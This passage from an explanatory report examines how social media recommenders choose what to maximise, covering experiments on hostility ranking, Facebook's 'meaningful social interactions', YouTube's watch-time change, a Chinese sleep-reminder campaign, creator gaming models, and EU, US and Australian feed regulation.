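Kruse and colleagues tested NAILS on past data from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*. One target was the mix of articles that editors had made available for recommendation, and another gave every category an equal share. Moving towards the editors' mix slightly improved predictions of what readers clicked, while moving towards equal shares generally made the predictions worse.

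NAILS moved individual readers' lists only slightly closer to the editors' mix. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, the average for a reader's top ten articles fell from 3.80 to 3.42 at best, while an older method, CaliRec, reached 0.50. NAILS aims for the right mix across all readers, not for each one, so this isn't necessarily a failure. No live readers used the system, and matching a target doesn't show that the public is better informed. Categories also don't measure quality, so the extra politics articles could be excellent reporting or political gossip.

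### What each method has to infer

Scoring a post for hostility doesn't require inferring what the user thinks or wants, which is an advantage over ranking for utility or enrichment, but it is harder to show that the ranking achieves its purpose.

| Method | What the platform must estimate to rank items | What would show that the method works |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring anti-democratic attitudes | Which attitudes a post would encourage | Measured changes in attitudes |
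| Bridging by approval | Who the opposing groups are, and what each would approve of | Better relations between the groups |
| Constrained matching | Users' utility and the audience each creator needs | Creators stay and users are better off over time |
| NAILS | Each article's category and each reader's chance of clicking | Evidence that the chosen mix serves its public purpose |

A platform could train its ranking directly on people's answers to questions about the other party, but this risks teaching the system to hide accurate news of a party's misconduct. That is less likely with Jia's method, which ranks posts by their content and uses people's attitudes only to test the result.

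### Who chooses the values

A company that ranks content to support democracy has to decide what democracy requires, and many people wouldn't trust it with that decision. Jia and colleagues accept that their method doesn't settle who should decide, and that people with bad intentions could also use it. The X experiment shows how easily they could do so, because the same software increased hostility when the researchers reversed the ranking.

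Supporters often reply that no ranking is neutral. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment in 2023, which found that switching people from a chronological feed to X's algorithm moved their political opinions in a conservative direction. A chronological feed isn't neutral either, because it favours whoever posts most often. The reply answers people who want platforms to leave values out of ranking, but it doesn't justify any particular choice of values. A company that states its aim openly still has to give others a reason to accept it.

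One response is to avoid judging content. *A Detox for Social Media*, from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, describes an experiment by William Brady and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026, with 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky. Compared with a chronological feed, an engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before the 2024 election and nearly 80 per cent after it. It also made users worse at judging what others on the network considered normal. An alternative that reduced the influence of extreme and very active accounts exposed users to less contentious content and kept the overall experience comparable.

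In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?*, Brady said the team wasn't making "any kind of top-down decision about content itself" and wanted the feed to represent the network's users more evenly. That aim is more modest than promoting democracy, but it still reflects a value. Campaigners for an unpopular cause who post a lot and hold views far from the average would lose reach along with abusive users.

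Another response is to let users choose the values used to rank their feeds. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, use a language model to label the basic human values each post expresses, then rank the feed according to weights on those values. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a system by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people rerank their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. Piccardi (2025), in *Down-ranking Polarizing Content Lowers Emotional Temperature on Social Media*, sees growing interest in this kind of control.

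User choice deals well with the worry about imposed values, but it partly gives up the societal objective. People who enjoy attacks on their opponents can ask for more such attacks, and the opponents still have no say. Few people use the controls they already have, so the default setting would determine what most users see.

Platforms therefore need some collective process for choosing the default. Jia and colleagues suggest involving users and affected communities in the choice of values. For example, a platform could ask a randomly selected panel of users to compare real feeds, choose a default and explain the choice publicly. Individuals could still change their own settings. A panel could still favour the majority, so it would need to hear from minorities whose posts the ranking might demote. Governments could also take part, although the law limits how far they can impose values on a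 feed.

### Mistakes and political bias

Total scores can agree even when there are large errors on particular attitudes. When posts were rated for biased judgement of facts, GPT-4 gave the same rating as the researchers for only 56 per cent of them. On support for undemocratic practices, agreement was no better than chance after adjusting for how rare high ratings were. The researchers had given 99 per cent of posts the lowest rating on that attitude, which made errors hard to avoid but had little effect on the totals.

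The human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Two members of the research team wrote the detailed rules and rated the posts, so their close agreement shows that they applied the rules consistently, not that people across the political spectrum would accept the results. A model that matched their ratings perfectly would reproduce any bias in them.

Neither Jia's experiments nor the X experiment found that the effects on readers differed significantly between Democrats and Republicans, but this doesn't prove that the model treats authors equally. A better test of that would use pairs of posts that are identical except for the party they attack. Even a model that passed could demote one side more often if that side was posting more hostile content, and the party affected would probably call this bias.

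Some anger is justified. Jia and colleagues warn that a ranking optimised for a single value could bury protest against injustice, and they recommend balancing several values. Stray and colleagues say they aim to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it. A model that uses emotional language as a warning sign will have difficulty distinguishing justified anger from destructive conflict, particularly when people are describing violence against their own community.

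### Changing opinions without telling people

Any ranking that reduces hostility changes how people feel about politics, and most of them won't notice. In the X experiment, 74 per cent of participants reported no effect on their experience. They had at least agreed to join a study, which ordinary users would not have done.

Jia told Northeastern Global News that the team deliberately removed no posts from X because of concerns about censorship. Anyone who scrolled far enough could still see every post. This is a meaningful limit on the intervention, but moving a post down so far that almost nobody reaches it still takes away most of its audience.

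The first mock-feed experiment suggests that people object mainly to what they can see. Participants whose feeds covered anti-democratic posts with warnings saw the site as a much greater threat to free expression than other participants did. Those whose feeds left out the same posts raised no such concern, presumably because they didn't know anything was missing. A platform therefore can't treat a lack of complaints as consent. It would have to tell people what the ranking demotes and why, and offer a feed without these demotions, even if some of those who most enjoy the hostile posts then switch back.

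## Changing the objective of a running system

A company that decides to rank for enrichment or for less hostility has to build the new objective into software that already serves a feed to millions of people. Several parts of that software use the old objective, so it can still influence the others after engineers remove it from one.

### The parts that engineers must change

Engineers may need to change the labels, the recorded outcomes that models learn to predict, such as clicks or survey answers. They may also need to retrain the prediction models, reset the weights, alter how the system selects candidates and replace the launch metric, which managers use to decide which changes go live.

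Suppose a platform has four videos for a user, and candidate selection passes on the two that the user is most likely to click.

| Video | Chance of a click | Chance of a click and a good rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The old system shows A. If engineers change only the final ranking to favour good ratings, the system shows B, because candidate selection still leaves out C. If they change candidate selection as well, it shows C. But clicks fall by 25 per cent with the first change and by another 20 per cent with the second, so a company that used clicks as its launch metric would reject both improvements.

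The platform's records also mostly describe videos that the old system chose, so a new model has many examples of people watching A and few of people watching C. Its estimates for C will be poor until the platform shows C to enough people.

### A sleep campaign that increased late-night use

A change to the feed can also cause a recommender to learn something its designers did not intend. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign against late-night use on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The platform ranks videos by predicted viewing time, likes, shares and other actions, weighted to reflect its business goals.

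Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly videos, most under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform added a small bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10 per cent of its users. The bonus ended for each person once one of the videos had appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 people from this group with 100,000 of the remaining users.

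About 18.5 per cent of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 per cent of the second. During the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75 per cent more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18 per cent more overall. The table shows the researchers' weekly estimates, which differ slightly from these daily ones.

| Week | Late-night use | Overall use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +13.8% | +2.1% |
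| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | Not significant |

These averages include the many people who never got a reminder. Among people who got one because of the bonus, Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by about 93 per cent. But this percentage is relative to the whole sample's average use. People who have the app open at 2 a.m. probably use it more at night than average, so the increase relative to their own habits was probably smaller.

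The researchers attribute the result to what the recommender learned about users. Before the campaign, it rarely showed some users celebrity videos, so it had little evidence of whether they liked such videos. The bonus put a celebrity in their feeds, and their responses gave the system new evidence of their interests. After the bonus ended, the system recommended more videos of related kinds. It was still maximising engagement, and its score did not account for the advice to go to sleep.

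Changes in the feed support this explanation. Games' share of recommendations rose by 3.9 per cent and stayed at that level for the next eight weeks, while the share of news and current affairs fell. The categories that gained most were generally those that celebrity fans already tended to see. Use of live streams, which the campaign's ranking bonus didn't affect, stayed the same.

The evidence for this mechanism is indirect, because the researchers couldn't observe the model updating its estimates. As they expected, the estimated shift towards celebrity videos was largest among people who had previously seen a moderate number of them, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The researchers also can't fully rule out that the celebrities made people fonder of the app in general. The reminders may have worked for some people. Late-night use fell by about 2 per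 cent among those who hadn't used the app at night in the week before the campaign, though this result could easily be chance.

The study didn't measure sleep or satisfaction, so it can't show whether people were worse off. Some may have enjoyed a feed that suited them better. But the campaign failed in its stated aim, probably because it changed what people saw without changing what the system maximised.

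### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube used to design its search results and suggestions to produce views, which rewarded videos that people clicked on and then abandoned. In September 2012, it explained that it now suggested videos that would increase a viewer's total watching time, including time spent on later videos. The company took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found. It also wanted to compete with television and earn more for its partners.

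YouTube made the change in stages, altering its suggested videos in March 2012 and announcing a similar change to search ranking months later. In between, a video with a misleading title could lose its place in the suggestions and still rank high in search.

Views fell sharply at first. Goodrow, who worked on the change, told Business Insider about alternating between pride and panic until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and watch time was rising. The rise in watch time is weak evidence that viewers were better off, because the system was designed to increase it. The steady number of visitors is slightly better evidence.

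Creators began to adapt within months. Some shortened their videos so that more people would watch to the end, and others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube replied that neither tactic would necessarily help, because it ranked videos by what they added to the whole viewing session. It also gave creators more data on how long people watched.

YouTube later added the surveys behind "valued watchtime" to deal with the hours that viewers regretted, but surveys weren't enough either because, as YouTube pointed out in 2021, someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. In 2019 the company began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, with the help of models trained on human evaluators' judgements. In the United States, this led to a 70 per cent drop in the time people spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels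 they didn't subscribe to.

YouTube now says long-term viewer satisfaction is one of its algorithm's two goals. But it added each new measure to the earlier ones, and the signals it listed in 2021 still included clicks and watch time.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that led to conversation. Mosseri (2018) wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and rank them higher. Posts from friends and family would also take priority over those from publishers and businesses. Facebook would continue to demote "engagement-bait", meaning posts that goad people into commenting.

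Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the change would improve well-being and that people would probably spend less time on the site. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a second motive in the company's internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

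Facebook measured its success with points for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned thirty. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on how the people involved were connected. Comments in a quarrel could earn as many points as comments in a friendly conversation. A post by the online publisher BuzzFeed about things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying" drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all of these had counted as significant, they would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers.

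By the company's own measures, the change partly worked. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as expected, while comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. People also found posts from close contacts more meaningful. But in Facebook's repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

Publishers and political parties changed what they posted. BuzzFeed's chief executive told Facebook that staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 per cent. Both accounts come from organisations with an interest in how Facebook treated them, and BuzzFeed had lost 13 per cent of its traffic. But Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually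 common among reshared posts. In a later experiment described by Tech Policy Press, removing reshared posts substantially reduced the political content people saw from untrustworthy sources.

Facebook responded piece by piece. By September 2020, it had cut reaction emojis to between zero and two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. In spring 2020, it also removed a prediction called "downstream MSI" from the ranking of health and civic posts, after tests showed that doing so reduced false content. This prediction raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it.

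The old objective continued to have an effect in two ways. First, an internal Facebook document noted that the model that recognised civic posts had poor coverage in many at-risk countries, so any political posts it missed there would have kept the old boost. The document described a test of removing part of the prediction for all content. Second, Facebook used MSI to judge a change meant to repair the damage that MSI had done. When staff proposed a wider removal to Zuckerberg in April 2020, he was open to testing it, but a memo recorded that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

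In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Further changes to the algorithm reduced the visibility of news between 2021 and 2024, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025).

### How creators respond to a new objective

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this kind of adaptation. Each creator chooses how much to invest in quality, which users like, and how much to use "gaming tricks" such as clickbait, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks are cheaper. The platform recommends one item to each user, choosing the highest-scoring item that the user would be willing to consume. In a simple version,

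engagement = quality + tricks

utility = 1 + quality − tricks

and users refuse anything with negative utility.

A creator who invests nothing in quality can use up to 1 unit of tricks such as clickbait before users leave, and one who invests 0.5 can use up to 1.5. Users therefore tolerate more tricks when quality is higher, and creators who compete for engagement use as many as users will tolerate. Under this model, quality and tricks should rise together, so even good articles will have misleading headlines.

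The table shows the average result with two creators and free tricks, once both have adapted to the ranking.

| Platform ranks by | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When a platform ranks by engagement, creators make good content but also use tricks that cancel out its value to users. Users would be better off with random recommendations, because creators would then have no reason to put effort into either quality or tricks. Ranking by quality is best for users, but it requires measuring quality directly, which platforms usually can't do.

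Making tricks more expensive can lower quality, because creators have less left to spend on it. If a unit of tricks costs half as much as a unit of quality, average quality falls from 0.67 to 0.14. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, so that creators don't have to spend resources working out how to game them. But in this example, making tricks more expensive also raises users' average utility slightly, from 0 to 0.08, because some items contain fewer tricks. The case for publishing a formula thus depends on whether the platform aims to improve quality or utility.

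The model also gives a commercial reason to consider other objectives. If users differ greatly in how much clickbait they tolerate, creators target narrow groups and invest little in quality. Ranking by quality can then produce more engagement than ranking by engagement. This doesn't hold when all users are alike, as the table shows.

The researchers looked for the predicted link between quality and tricks in survey data from 1,730 people about tweets. They measured tricks by angry language and quality by the number of likes. The two rose together only weakly, with a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement feed. Likes are also a poor measure of quality, since people may like a tweet because it is angry. The experiences of YouTube and Facebook are better evidence that creators adapt, though they can't confirm the model's more precise predictions.

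### Why short tests mislead

Companies usually decide on a change after an A/B test lasting a few weeks, which may be too short for users to settle into new habits. For example, removing quality scores on Facebook led people to see more posts after a month but made them less active after two years.

The model also needs time to adjust. It starts with data from the old system and improves as it learns from what the new one shows, so a good objective can look worse than it is in an early test. The model may also learn from the test and control groups at once. Luo and colleagues note that what the recommender learned from people in the sleep campaign could have altered recommendations for everyone else. That would make the two groups look more alike, and the comparison would understate the campaign's effect.

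Creators hardly respond to a small test of a new ranking. Suppose a sensational version of a video attracts 30 per cent more viewers than a plain one under the old ranking, but 50 per cent fewer under the new one. If 1 per cent of users have the new ranking, the sensational version still attracts 29 per cent more viewers in total, and the creator will keep making it. After a full launch, the plain version would attract twice as many viewers as the sensational one.

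The test therefore measures how the new ranking performs on content made for the old one. This mismatch can make a good objective look worse than it is, because creators haven't yet made the content it would reward. It can also make an objective look safer than it is, because nobody has learned to exploit it yet. A longer test would give users and the model time to adjust, but creators would still get most of their audience under the old ranking.

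Short tests do have uses. One week was enough to show that the sleep campaign had increased late-night use, but not that the increase would last for two months after the reminders stopped.

### Checks on a new objective

A company needs to judge a new objective by an outcome that the system isn't trained to improve. YouTube keeps some of the star ratings from its surveys out of its training data and compares them with its model's predictions. This is a good test of the model's accuracy, but it can't show whether the ratings reflect what people value. To check that, the company could ask a random sample of users a different question, such as whether, a week later, they are glad they spent the time.

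A company changing its objective also needs a long holdout, in which a random group stays on the old system for a year or more. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues) lists an internal document about surveying a "2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout", so Facebook has done something similar. The old system should learn only from the holdout group's data, or it will gradually absorb the effects of the new one. Even then, people in the holdout will see posts that creators have adapted to the new ranking. To measure that effect, the company would have to launch the change in some countries or language communities before others and compare what creators produce in each.

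Monitoring for gaming should start before the launch to provide a baseline. Reviewers could regularly rate a random sample of new posts, including ones few people see, for quality and for tricks such as begging for comments. If the predicted value of posts keeps rising while the reviewers' ratings fall, creators have probably found a weakness in the objective. Facebook made at least some effort of this kind, since another document on the list concerns filtering engagement bait, bullying and excessive comments out of an MSI metric.

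The company should also decide in advance which results would make it reverse the change. Facebook had surveys showing dissatisfaction within months of the 2018 launch, and by April 2019 its researchers were reporting that political parties had become more negative. In August 2021, it was still only testing a broader correction for political posts.

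## Who can change the objective, and what it costs them

Engineers can build a ranking for a new objective, but senior managers decide whether to launch it. Most large social platforms depend on advertising revenue, and the longer people stay, the more adverts a platform can show them, as 张 points out in *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (2026). Albert, Sax and Helberger argue in *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that manipulative and addictive designs are a predictable result of this business model. They add that companies know far more about their users than users know about the companies.

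Stray and Hadfield (2023) write in *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* that some platform employees agree with critics who want long-term value to replace engagement. Stray and Hadfield worked for two years with Meta employees and others on an experiment that adjusted volunteers' Facebook feeds over several months in response to the volunteers' feedback. But managers answer for usage figures, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* that Meta has presented a rise in time spent on Instagram as a success.

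### When a better ranking pays for itself

The commercial case for a better objective is that satisfied users stay for more years. Suppose the average user brings in $50 in advertising revenue a year, and 80 per cent of users are still there the following year. A new ranking cuts time spent, and therefore revenue, by 10 per cent, but raises the share of users who stay each year to 85 per cent. The table uses these invented numbers to show the revenue per original user.

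| | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $50.00 | $45.00 |
| Year 2 | $40.00 | $38.25 |
| Year 3 | $32.00 | $32.51 |
| Year 4 | $25.60 | $27.64 |
| First five years together | $168.08 | $166.89 |
| All years together | $250 | $300 |

The new ranking earns 20 per cent more in the end, but its total revenue doesn't overtake the old ranking's until the sixth year. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's figures sees only the loss of $5 per user. If investors discount each later year's revenue by a further 10 per cent, the advantage shrinks from 20 per cent to 7 per cent.

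YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos produced gains within months, and Facebook's quality scores did so within two years. Both changes pushed down poor content. The argument for expecting gains is much weaker for a ranking that lets a student go back to studying, because the platform may never recover that time.

When a platform gives up some of its users' time, competitors may gain it, which puts the platform at a further disadvantage. A rule that applied to every platform would remove part of this disadvantage, so regulation could help even a company that already wants to change.

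### Business models that depend less on time

A subscription service earns the same fee from someone who watches ten hours a month as from someone who watches forty. It can recommend one good film instead of five forgettable episodes without losing revenue, provided the subscriber renews. But falling use may mean that someone is about to cancel, so the company still has a reason to care about viewing time. Since 2022 Netflix has also sold a cheaper plan with adverts, on which extra viewing brings in more advertising revenue.

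Public-service broadcasters have more freedom to change the objective. The BBC gets most of its income from a licence fee, and its charter gives it a mission to inform, educate and entertain. It can therefore count a well-informed audience as a success even if people watch less. But it can't ignore usage altogether, because a broadcaster that few people watch will struggle to justify public money.

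Subscription services and public broadcasters have less reason to maximise the time users spend, but they still face the inversion problem of finding out what those users value.

### Chronological feeds in the 2020 US election

The best public measurements of what a platform loses by giving up its ranking come from an experiment with Meta. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to either a chronological feed or their usual feed for three months around the 2020 election.

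The participants were heavy users. On Facebook, those with the usual feed spent 73 per cent more time than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more, which is about a fifth less time than the first group. On Instagram the figures were 107 and 84 per cent, a difference of about a tenth. Instagram users with chronological feeds also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so some of the time Meta lost went to its rivals.

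The chronological feeds contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, they also contained less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The researchers found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or the other main attitudes they measured.

Three months may be too short to change political attitudes, and most of the participants' friends still had ranked feeds. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also noted that Meta had temporarily changed its usual algorithm around the election to suppress misinformation, so the ranked feed may have shown less untrustworthy content than it would have in an ordinary month. The drop in time spent on the platform is harder to attribute to these limitations, and it gives an advertising company a good reason not to give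 up ranked feeds voluntarily.

### Instagram's warning

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, gave a much larger figure on 10 September 2026, two days after Australia published a draft law on feeds. Constantin reports that he told Australian journalists engagement can fall by as much as 50 per cent on a chronological feed, and that satisfaction scores drop steeply. He added that brands and publishers come to dominate such a feed. He also argued that creators who rely on Instagram to reach an audience would suffer (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*).

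Mosseri has a conflict of interest, since Meta sells advertising and would have to comply with the law. "As much as" also describes the worst case, not the average. But the figure doesn't contradict the 2020 experiment, because engagement can include likes and comments as well as time. Instagram also shows many more posts from strangers than it did in 2020, so removing them would now change the feed more.

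Constantin replies that less time on the platform is what the law's supporters want. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, similarly asks whether a drop in engagement is bad for anyone except the platforms. This argument answers the engagement figure well, but not the satisfaction figure. Twitter users in the study by Milli and colleagues slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so some loss of satisfaction is plausible.

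The drop might shrink over time. People who follow hundreds of accounts do so knowing that the algorithm will hide most of the posts, and they might follow fewer accounts if it stopped hiding them. A survey taken soon after the switch would be too early to measure this adjustment.

### Removing personalisation is not replacing the objective

A chronological feed has no objective to maximise, but it still favours accounts that post often. If someone follows 90 friends who each post once a week and 10 brands that each post five times a day, the friends produce about 13 posts a day and the brands 50. A tenth of the accounts therefore fill four-fifths of the feed. Mosseri is right about this problem, though Constantin argues that Instagram helped to cause it by rewarding professional accounts for posting so much.

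Personalisation and the objective are separate choices, as these examples show.

| Objective | Personalised | The same for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Posts this user is likely to react to | The most-liked posts of the day |
| Utility | Posts this user would probably call worthwhile | Posts that a panel of users found worthwhile |

A law that bans personalisation could leave users with a list of the most-liked posts, which still favours whatever provokes a reaction. It could also block better objectives such as enrichment, which requires a record of each person's choices and ratings because an item that enriches one person may bore another.

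### The Knight-Georgetown proposal

*Long-Term User Value* (2025), from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes replacing engagement with the goal of serving users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences", meaning those that come from slow, reflective ("system 2") thinking. Platforms could choose how to do this.

The institute considers the best evidence to be the preferences that people express through settings and controls. Because only a fraction of users use these, a platform could also look at which accounts people follow, survey users, or predict the survey answers of those who didn't reply. It could also ask small groups to deliberate at length, then apply their conclusions to everyone.

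To show that it serves long-term value under this standard, a platform needs evidence of wishes that users, or a representative group of them, have expressed. Engagement and frequent return visits aren't enough, so a company that relied on Agarwal's method would also need evidence from what users say.

The institute's main report, *Better Feeds*, proposes duties for platforms based on the definition. Platforms would have to publish the data and weights behind their rankings, how they measure long-term value, and which metrics they use to judge their product teams. They would also have to offer users a choice of rankings, including at least one that serves long-term value, which minors would get by default.

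Platforms would also run long holdout experiments, publish the overall results and have independent auditors check them. If users of the new design reported more regret or loss of self-control than the holdout group, the platform could hardly claim that the design served users' long-term wishes.

Such a test is feasible for a large platform. Suppose 30 per cent of people using one version regret much of the time they spend on it, compared with 28 per cent for the other. By a standard rule of thumb, the platform would need about 8,200 answers from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If only 2 per cent of people answer, it would have to ask about 410,000 in each group, and those who answered might still differ from those who didn't.

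The institute suggests that outside researchers survey people about regret as a further check. To compare two versions of a feed, the researchers would need the platform to tell them which version each person had.

Holdouts also raise an ethical problem when the change is meant to protect people. TikTok kept about 10 per cent of its users in a control group that did not receive design changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that the group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the changes would have saved him, but a rule that requires holdouts should exempt protections against serious harm, or at least exclude minors from the control group and make the company stop a test when one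 group is clearly worse off.

### European Union law

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommenders use. The largest platforms must also offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. In addition, they must assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their services, including risks to mental health, and this duty is broad enough to cover the ranking itself.

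The European Commission has used the Act against TikTok three times in 2026. In February it objected to features such as infinite scroll, which it said could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July it issued a finding about protections on minors' accounts.

The third finding, on 6 November, was about the recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, TikTok shows people more of a type of content the more they interact with it. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin reports that officials knew of no earlier enforcement action anywhere against a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The officials want TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want, instead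 of signals such as watch time.

The Commission also found that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues measured a large effect using automated accounts, but their measurement covered only 200 videos, so both findings could be right.

All three findings are preliminary. TikTok called the November finding "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). TikTok can examine and challenge the evidence. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its annual global revenue.

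The Commission has proposed two further laws. The KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. The Digital Fairness Act followed on 11 November. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

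The KIDS Act comes close to regulating the objective, but it regulates the signals a system uses rather than what the system uses them to maximise. A platform could use survey answers and lists of followed accounts to predict viewing time more accurately, and go on maximising viewing time. Conversely, Google's satisfaction model uses time spent to help predict how people would rate an item. The word "solely" in the Act also allows token compliance, since a platform could add a survey prediction with too small a weight to change the ranking.

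### The Digital Fairness Act

Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for daily use and some interactions with AI systems. It would mostly require companies to provide an off switch. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission considered turning off attention-maximising features by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, compares the result to cookie banners, which leave people to protect themselves through many small choices. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent preferred that people opt in to such features.

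An off switch for a feature such as autoplay can help users even though the ranking stays the same. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, if turning off autoplay cut the moreishness of the gossip videos from 0.8 to 0.5, the user would watch three items instead of six, and their utility would rise from −2 to 1. But the platform would still have a reason to look for videos that are harder to stop watching.

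The proposal also states that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026). Consumer law could then treat a design that distorts the decision to keep scrolling much like one that distorts the decision to buy something.

The Commission estimates that the measures would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. The estimated running cost to businesses is €678 million a year. The benefit depends heavily on how much of people's time online counts as lost, which can't be determined from their behaviour.

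Companies including Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing law deals with these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The think tank ITIF (2026) objects that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder and that the Commission confuses addiction with attention. It argues that books and television might also count as addictive under the proposal's reference to "compulsive" or "excessive" use.

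The objection to the word "addictive" is fair, but the case for an off switch doesn't require a diagnosis of addiction. The experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found evidence of unwanted use among ordinary adults.

The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal. It would apply 12 months after entering into force, with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

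### American state laws and lawsuits

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, both from 2024, restrict feeds that use information about a minor or the minor's device to select items, unless a parent consents. Minors can still see posts from accounts they follow. New York's attorney general proposed detailed rules in September 2025, and the state's law takes effect 180 days after those rules are final.

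NetChoice, an industry group, challenged California's law as a violation of free speech. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the restriction on feeds stand but blocked a rule that hid like counts from minors by default. The court left open whether free speech protects personalised feeds. It found that the answer could depend on how each company's algorithm works, so NetChoice couldn't settle the matter for all its members at once.

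Lawsuits put pressure on companies by making harmful designs more expensive, but damages don't determine what a company should maximise instead. In March 2026, 张 reports, a Los Angeles court held Meta and Google mainly responsible for psychological harm to a young woman who said their apps had hooked her as a child. The court awarded $6 million, a tiny sum for either company, but four states, including California and Colorado, are seeking $1.4 trillion from Meta. Clay Calvert, a media-law specialist, told reporters that a series of similar rulings would force companies to rethink how they design their platforms and deliver content.

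### Australia's choice of feed

*Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reported on 25 November 2026 that Australian platforms will have to let users turn algorithms off. *My feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026) describes the government's September draft, which required platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose between a default feed that includes personalised recommendations and one that shows only the friends and creators they follow. The choice is for people over 16, because Australia already bars younger users from holding accounts.

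The notification should reach many people who would never open a settings menu. But *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that most experts would have preferred algorithmic content to be off by default. Defaults matter a lot here, as Meta found with hidden like counts.

According to So, the bill also raises penalties to 5 per cent of global revenue and aims to let people sue over harm from a platform's design. The platform will choose the objective for people who keep the personalised feed.

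The table compares what these measures regulate.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it regulates |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act: feed without profiling | In force | Data and user's choice |
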